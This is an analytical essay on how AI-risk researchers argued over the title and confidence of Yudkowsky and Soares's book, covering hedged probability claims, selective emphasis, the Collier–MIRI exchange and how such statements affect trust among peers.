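The fourth premise allows a speaker to omit a qualification that wouldn't change what the reader should do. This is in tension with the other premises. If a 20% risk calls for the same response as a 98% risk, a speaker can give the lower figure and lose nothing, unless people won't act on it. The defence therefore depends heavily on the third premise, for which the evidence is mixed.

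Neel Nanda thinks a claim of more than 20% would support many of the same conclusions as a claim of more than 98%. In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, he added that a thoughtful reader can easily attack the higher figure, and that he expects it to put many people off, with good reason. He was "somewhat sad" about the choice, though he thought the book probably did more good than harm.

How far he is right depends on the policy. Suppose a halt would cut the risk in half. Someone who puts the risk at 98% would expect the halt to lower it by 49 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 20% would expect a drop of 10. Both should accept a halt that does 5% as much harm as extinction would. If the harm rises to 30%, because enforcement might start a war, only the first person should accept. The difference between the two estimates therefore hardly matters for safety testing or monitoring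 AI chips, but it matters a great deal for the more dangerous ways of enforcing a ban.

Smith told Shapira much the same thing. Shapira's P(doom) is about 50%, and Smith did not think the gap between that and his own 10% mattered for "the direction policy needs to go right now", though he expected that they would still favour different policies. Agreement on direction is enough when campaigners only want people to take AI more seriously, but a legislator voting on a treaty also has to decide how far to go.

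The semi-outsider's review suggests how people might receive a hedged claim. The reviewer found the burden of proof set by the title "unreasonably high", and saw less difference than people on LessWrong do between everyone dying and most people dying or suffering. But the reviewer agreed that there was at least a 10% chance that more than half of humanity would die, suffer severely, or meet some equivalent fate, and would instantly press a magic pause button that had no side effects. This fits Nanda's argument, although a button with no side effects would also be worth pressing if the chance were 1%.

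The book's uncompromising tone may still have helped. The reviewer had suspected that AI executives talked of extinction to advertise their products, and found Yudkowsky and Soares "much more convincing" because they seemed sincere and proposed something that would hurt the companies' profits. A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 20% and asked for the same restrictions would also have those advantages, since neither requires near-certainty.

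A speaker may drop a hedge because it is irrelevant to supporting a treaty, but readers decide what else to use the claim for. Some might decide not to have children, or give up on a career whose rewards are ten years away. For those decisions, it matters whether the speaker thinks the chance of survival is 2% or 80%.

### Different emphasis for different listeners

Drake Thomas, who works in the AI industry, gave a more defensible account of why someone might sound different in different places. On LessWrong, he argues that crude attempts to get AIs to do safety research have much more than a 1% chance of turning out all right. He doesn't keep adding that it would be nice if everyone just stopped, because he considers that as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Among people who just think working on AI is cool, he argues that the technology is insanely dangerous and that they aren't nearly cautious enough,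 and he says little about the chance that things go well.

His statements in the two conversations are compatible, though someone comparing them could accuse him of telling each group the opposite of what he tells the other. In both, he argues for whatever his listeners are neglecting and briefly mentions the other half of his view, partly so that neither group dismisses him as an enemy. This is ordinary selective emphasis, and it probably gives both groups a more accurate picture.

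Thomas does not excuse one-sidedness in books and newspaper articles. He considers complaints about it "very reasonable" when a text is aimed at a broad audience. A writer on LessWrong can leave out what everyone there already accepts, but the general public has no such common ground. It includes both people who have never heard of the danger and people who are already terrified.

### Softened statements

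Soares made the opposite complaint about one-sidedness. In a tweet that Raemon copied into the same discussion, he said it was weird that people building AI would say "this tech I'm making has a 25% chance of killing everyone" without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including them, were stopped. He thought they could say so and carry on working if they believed that they would do it more safely than another company would.

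A commenter on Soares's courage post, who reasons from a risk of about 25%, explained why somebody might honestly not want to say "this should stop" without specifying how. At that level of risk, a coalition to stop AI could easily make many possible futures worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to end. They were right in a sense, but how it ended mattered enormously. Someone replied that this caution gets garbled on its way to the public, because people who would love AI development to stop, but fear a badly designed halt, end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter agreed, admitted to having done this at times, and now tries to include the "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" part.

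Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, made a harsher version of the charge against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a 2026 exchange, Bensinger accepted that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Amodei had given the number in an interview because somebody asked for it, and few people outside the field would understand that the phrase could mean mass death. Bensinger thought that critics should judge the company by the average of its statements, giving more weight to those it tries to make more visible. He found Anthropic far too reassuring by that measure.

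This is a better standard than looking for the scariest or mildest thing someone has said, and people could apply it to MIRI as well. Bensinger gave examples, though, and did not calculate the average. One was a statement to lawmakers in which Amodei called the long-term risks "abstract and distant". Bensinger found this inexcusable from someone who expects powerful AI so soon. He did not date the remark, and the fault would be less serious if Amodei's forecasts were longer at the time. Bensinger also cited Greenblatt's criticism of Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Greenblatt thought that people skimming it might not realise that Amodei saw a substantial possibility of most humans being killed. He also thought it implied that Anthropic had the problem under control.

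An opponent whom Bensinger quotes answered that the reason Anthropic's people had not called the situation hopeless was that they "genuinely believe something different". The same appeal to sincere belief is used to defend Yudkowsky and Soares's title, and it is just as good here, but it explains only why Anthropic did not call the situation hopeless. Bensinger replied that he had never asked it to. A company can believe that it has a chance of making superintelligence safe and still put the danger on its front page.

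Bensinger himself had misread a softened text, a short critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He took MacAskill to be fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris pointed out that the review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", and said he understood MacAskill to put that risk at maybe 5% overall and to think the companies reckless. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said that Bensinger had misunderstood him, but he had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked a sense of alarm, since many readers would not know his broader views. He was happy to add that "the current situation is f-ing crazy". Shlegeris put part of the blame on the reader because, in his experience, people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine" as a guarantee.

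## What the disputes did to trust among technical peers

Bensinger misread MacAskill partly because MacAskill's short review didn't say how alarmed he was. Colleagues treat each other's public statements as evidence of what the writer believes, and they give that belief some weight because no one person can check every argument about AI risk. This works only if what writers say publicly depends on what they believe.

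### How a sentence stops being evidence

Suppose a peer thinks an author's real estimate of the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 98% or 60%. If the author would publish the sentence "everyone dies" in either case, the peer can't learn from it which estimate he holds.

A more careful author might be 90% likely to write the sentence if he believed 98%, and only 30% likely if he believed 60%. The peer's belief in the higher figure should then rise from 50% to

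(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%.

The careful author can also reassure people by replacing the sentence with a milder one. He does this 10% of the time if he believes the figure is 98%, and 70% of the time if he believes it is 60%. When a peer sees the milder sentence, his belief in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 12.5%.

If the peer thinks the author is equally likely to be either kind, the chance of seeing the sentence becomes 95% if the claim is true and 65% if it is false, and the peer's belief rises only to 59%. A careful author therefore loses nearly two-thirds of the effect of his words because the peer can't tell which kind he is.

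This can happen without anyone lying. Raemon puts the chance that everyone dies at about 60%, yet he defended the book's title at length. A colleague who read only the name of his post, *The title is reasonable*, could not tell whether he believed 60% or 98%, though he gave his figures in the text.

The example fits Yudkowsky himself less well. His colleagues had known for years that he was nearly certain of doom, so the title added little to what they knew. It was more of a problem for other people, who had to decide what they would convey by recommending the book.

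### Why some worried researchers would not promote the book

In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Soares called it "surprising and sad" that so many people who shared his worry were refusing to promote a book for a general audience. He caricatured them as complaining that it did not do justice to their unpublished plans for pitting AIs against each other. He wanted them to say that the situation was insane and the world should stop. In his view, they could still add that they had ideas with a decent chance of working, but that nobody should bet the Earth on them. He acknowledged that some people were doing this.

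Shlegeris answered that he hadn't meant this at all and didn't know of anyone who had said it. Greenblatt's reasons had little to do with the book's contents, though he had accused its defenders of something like a motte-and-bailey. He wasn't sure whether it would be good or bad to make Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent as representatives of the movement to avoid AI takeover. He said he had "a wide variety of reasons" for this doubt, which he didn't list, and that it outweighed other considerations. He also wasn't sure he wanted to promote books.

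Soares, the president of MIRI, had also misjudged some of his best-known critics. He had heard the argument about AIs trading with distant civilisations so often that he assumed Greenblatt and others of similar prominence considered it a substantial reason for optimism. In a short public exchange, Greenblatt explained that the argument made him reluctant to say "everyone dies" but did not make him very optimistic. Soares apologised for implying otherwise and changed his mind about his critics' views.

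Vladimir Nesov had a more principled reason for keeping some distance. Raemon had ended his post by asking readers not to "awkwardly distance" themselves from the book over unimportant differences. Nesov replied that this conflated supporting a cause with agreeing with its claims. He would endorse policies whose supporters say things he disagrees with, but he wouldn't tone down the disagreement. He thought people should keep track of even tiny disagreements, because small details add up to large errors. He abbreviated the book's title as "IABI", leaving out "everyone dies", which let him recommend the book without affirming its claim. Raemon admitted that he had written the paragraph containing his request at five in the morning and wasn't satisfied with it.

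The signalling example shows why Nesov's position makes sense. If everyone who fears AI promoted the book whatever they thought of it, nobody could learn anything about its arguments from their praise. Soares could reply that he wanted them to say the world should stop, which most of them could have done without praising the book.

Neel Nanda thought the book was overconfident but not a serious breach of the norms for honest argument. He said the authors were acting reasonably given their beliefs, and that it was "perfectly reasonable" for people who disagreed with him to act on different premises. The dispute lost the book some support but also gained it some. Another commenter, who already believed the book's premise but was undecided about buying it, bought ten copies after reading Raemon's post and the surrounding argument, mostly to give to a public library.

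### Rohin Shah gives up on correcting people

Shah told Raemon that few people would read a less sensational argument, which also explained his own behaviour. He said he had given up on "LW group epistemics", meaning the ability of LessWrong's users to reason well together. He had learned from experience that sensational writing is what changes minds there. He could have rebutted parts of Raemon's post, but he expected a rebuttal to have no effect because it would not produce any "single-sentence takedowns suitable for Twitter".

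Shah said he had gradually stopped engaging with one topic after another. The book did not cause this, and he blamed tribalism and sensationalism among both optimists and pessimists. He had not looked for the underlying causes, but said he would start with what changed after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, offered Christiano's post "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" as a counterexample, since he thought it had changed some minds. Shah agreed that it was a great post, but he thought it had mostly helped people who no longer write on the site and had probably relied on Christiano's existing reputation. Raemon noticed that many readers had treated Christiano and Yudkowsky as rival leaders to rally around. He also conceded that the more pessimistic users were playing a worse role in the site's discussions than he had first acknowledged.

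Shlegeris was less gloomy. He thought LessWrong had some "extremely unreasonable MIRI partisans", but that they were a minority of the people he dealt with. Arguing there sharpened his ideas, and he believed that he and his Redwood colleagues had made other users more thoughtful about AI risk. Shah suggested that Shlegeris could get most of these benefits from private conversations. Another user replied that it would be a pity if Shlegeris and Greenblatt moved their comments somewhere private, because many people learned from them.

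If critics do leave, an outsider who reads the forum to learn what informed people think will see more agreement than exists. When nobody disputes a claim, readers can't easily tell whether everyone accepts it or the people who would have disputed it have stopped bothering.

### Clara Collier's review and MIRI's reply

The sharpest exchange between people who share much of the concern was over a review in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. In the review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier counts herself among those who seriously worry about superintelligent AI. She understood why such people might welcome any book that drew attention to the danger, but she disagreed because "details matter" and slightly different stories about how AI might take over call for quite different research and policies. She argued that the strict chip controls Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book follow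 from a very specific set of beliefs that they hardly defend, chiefly that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it.

Collier also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence selectively. They argue that AIs will have alien values because engineers grow them instead of designing them by hand. But according to Collier, Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design them by hand. She wrote that their thesis seemed "selectively permeable to evidence", because they cite facts that support it and rely on reasoning alone when the facts don't.

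The signalling problem also applies to arguments. If Yudkowsky would have predicted alien values no matter how engineers built AI, then his prediction is not evidence that the present method is especially dangerous. The prediction could still be correct, since two methods can both be dangerous.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI researcher agreed that details matter but argued that Collier had got several wrong. In the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until well after humanity has lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way to show that their argument doesn't need an "intelligence explosion". The researcher also did not remember Yudkowsky making the 2006 argument as Collier described it, and disputed her claim that controls on owning more than eight top chips would "tank the global economy". Eight such chips cost over $200,000, and few people have them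 at home.

Collier and the researcher disagreed most about whether humanity gets only one attempt. Collier argued that if AI improves gradually, people will have several. The researcher compared superintelligence to a newly detected asteroid. Engineers' knowledge of spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it.

Raemon reported in a footnote that Christiano and Shlegeris had both complained that Yudkowsky conflated the claim that people must succeed on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can't learn anything important beforehand. Raemon considered this a valid complaint about Yudkowsky, but not about the book's title. The researcher defended the first claim and rejected the second.

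Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that her earlier drafts had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from other kinds of rapid progress, but that she had then chosen "the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She still thought that the takeover story depended on a radical jump between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She had overstated her own case while criticizing an overstated book, and had to narrow it when somebody objected. This was an ordinary concession, since she did not return to the stronger version.

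She then said that her view was close to that of the people she was criticising. She would agree with the claim "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die", but she pointed out that the book's actual title makes a stronger one. Many readers had misunderstood her position, and she thought she had probably been wrong to say so little about it in the review.

The two also wanted different things from a review. The MIRI researcher had hoped Collier's would "help our cause", felt "sad and confused" by it, and urged allies not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Collier had written that she cared less about whether the book raised awareness than about whether its arguments were sound. Taymon Beal, a commenter on Raemon's post, suggested that this difference had soured the whole debate. In Beal's account, some people judged the book on the merits of its arguments,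 others treated it as an attempt to influence the world, and each group began to doubt the other's competence and good faith. Beal called the idea "not fully baked", but it fits this exchange well.

### Honesty, judgement and representation

A peer can lose trust in an author's honesty, judgement, or suitability to represent the field. A peer who doubts an author's honesty can't rely on anything the author reports, but one who doubts only the author's judgement can still trust the author to report their own beliefs accurately. A peer can also think an author is honest and usually right, but prefer that someone else speak to legislators.

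There is little sign that named peers lost trust in Yudkowsky and Soares's honesty. Nanda and Raemon took them to be sincere, as did Scott Alexander in his *Book Review*. Collier complains that their beliefs are too fixed, which is almost the opposite of accusing them of dishonesty. MIRI hopes that speaking plainly will earn it a reputation for candour. According to Raemon, Yudkowsky and Soares had spent about eight years toning themselves down because people told them they were bad at public relations. He thinks they felt this achieved little. Peers who don't share their conclusions still seem to believe they mean what they say, so their candour has worked to that extent.

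Doubts about judgement are much more common. Nanda found the authors unreasonably overconfident, and Collier said that they were "persistently unable to update their priors". Yudkowsky himself had warned that "AI 2027" was sacrificing credibility with its title. But most of this distrust probably predates the book. Christiano had published his disagreements with Yudkowsky long before, and Collier said MIRI had become increasingly isolated over the years. The record does not show how many peers began to doubt the authors' judgement because of the book.

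Greenblatt's comment is the clearest evidence of a concern about representation. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows why that concern matters. The reviewer knew that many AI researchers had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and expected the book to explain why experts are so concerned because Yudkowsky was "the founder of AI safety". The book disappointed the reviewer, who had been judging the experts' case by a version that many of them would not have written.

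Raemon was less worried about this. He argued that political movements often have an extreme wing that makes the moderates look reasonable, citing Malcolm X and Martin Luther King. But an extreme wing helps moderates only if the public can tell the two apart. An official who has read only one argument for AI risk, in one book, may not know there is a moderate wing.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers how much they trust colleagues who warn of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts about the risk itself and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied an audience at Harvard and compared the results with a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should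 be a global priority. These views don't measure trust, since people can agree that the risk is a priority and still distrust those who warn of it, or disagree and still think them honest.

The evidence on trust is a small set of forum comments by a self-selected group, plus one review and the argument that followed. People who were indifferent to the book had no reason to comment. The thread may make relations look better than they are, because people who had already given up on LessWrong would mostly be missing, or worse, because annoyed people tend to write more. A useful survey would have separate questions about honesty, judgement and representation. It would also have researchers estimate an author's real credence before and after seeing the author's headline.

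### Habits that might limit the damage

One easy remedy is to state the condition beside the headline. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in the text of their book, where the thesis sentence limits the claim to current techniques and understanding. But peers still argued about how much progress those words allow for, so a vague condition removes only part of the confusion. Covers also have little room for conditions, and hardly anyone would buy a book with Collier's alternative title, but a subtitle or the first page has more room.

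Publishing full probabilities would best restore the information that the sentence "everyone dies" can leave out. An author whose credence is 60% might sincerely use that sentence as a summary, but could not write "98%" without lying. In the example, a published figure from an honest author fully answers the peer's question. Christiano's list shows that publishing such figures is practical, but also that people will quote them without their conditions. An appendix or a forum post would probably be enough for colleagues, who are the most likely to look for one.

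Writers can also make clear whose view they are giving. Harms began his reply to Bentham's Bulldog by saying that he is an alignment researcher at MIRI. The MIRI researcher who answered Collier mentioned in a footnote that they and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. A reader who knows this won't assume that all his colleagues share his near-certainty. A book for the public could partly address Greenblatt's concern by saying that many researchers who fear an AI takeover think it much less likely. This would weaken the book's argument somewhat, since a reader may reasonably ask why those researchers disagree.

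The last habit is to acknowledge agreement before criticising. Harms noted at the start that Bentham's Bulldog gets "the most important part right", and called him smart and clearly in good faith. Even Drake Thomas, who defended leaving out what LessWrong readers already accept, thought it good practice to signal agreement "at least a little". Collier's experience suggests that a brief mention may not be enough, since many readers misunderstood her even though she had said in passing that she worried about superintelligence.

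This habit could easily become a test of loyalty. If critics have to declare that the world should stop building AI before anybody will listen, people who don't believe it will learn to say it too. Their colleagues would then learn little from the declaration, just as they learn little from an author who would write "everyone dies" regardless. Critics can avoid this by naming the particular claims they accept. Collier did so when she said which title she would have agreed with, and her colleagues learned more about her view than they would have from a general statement of support.
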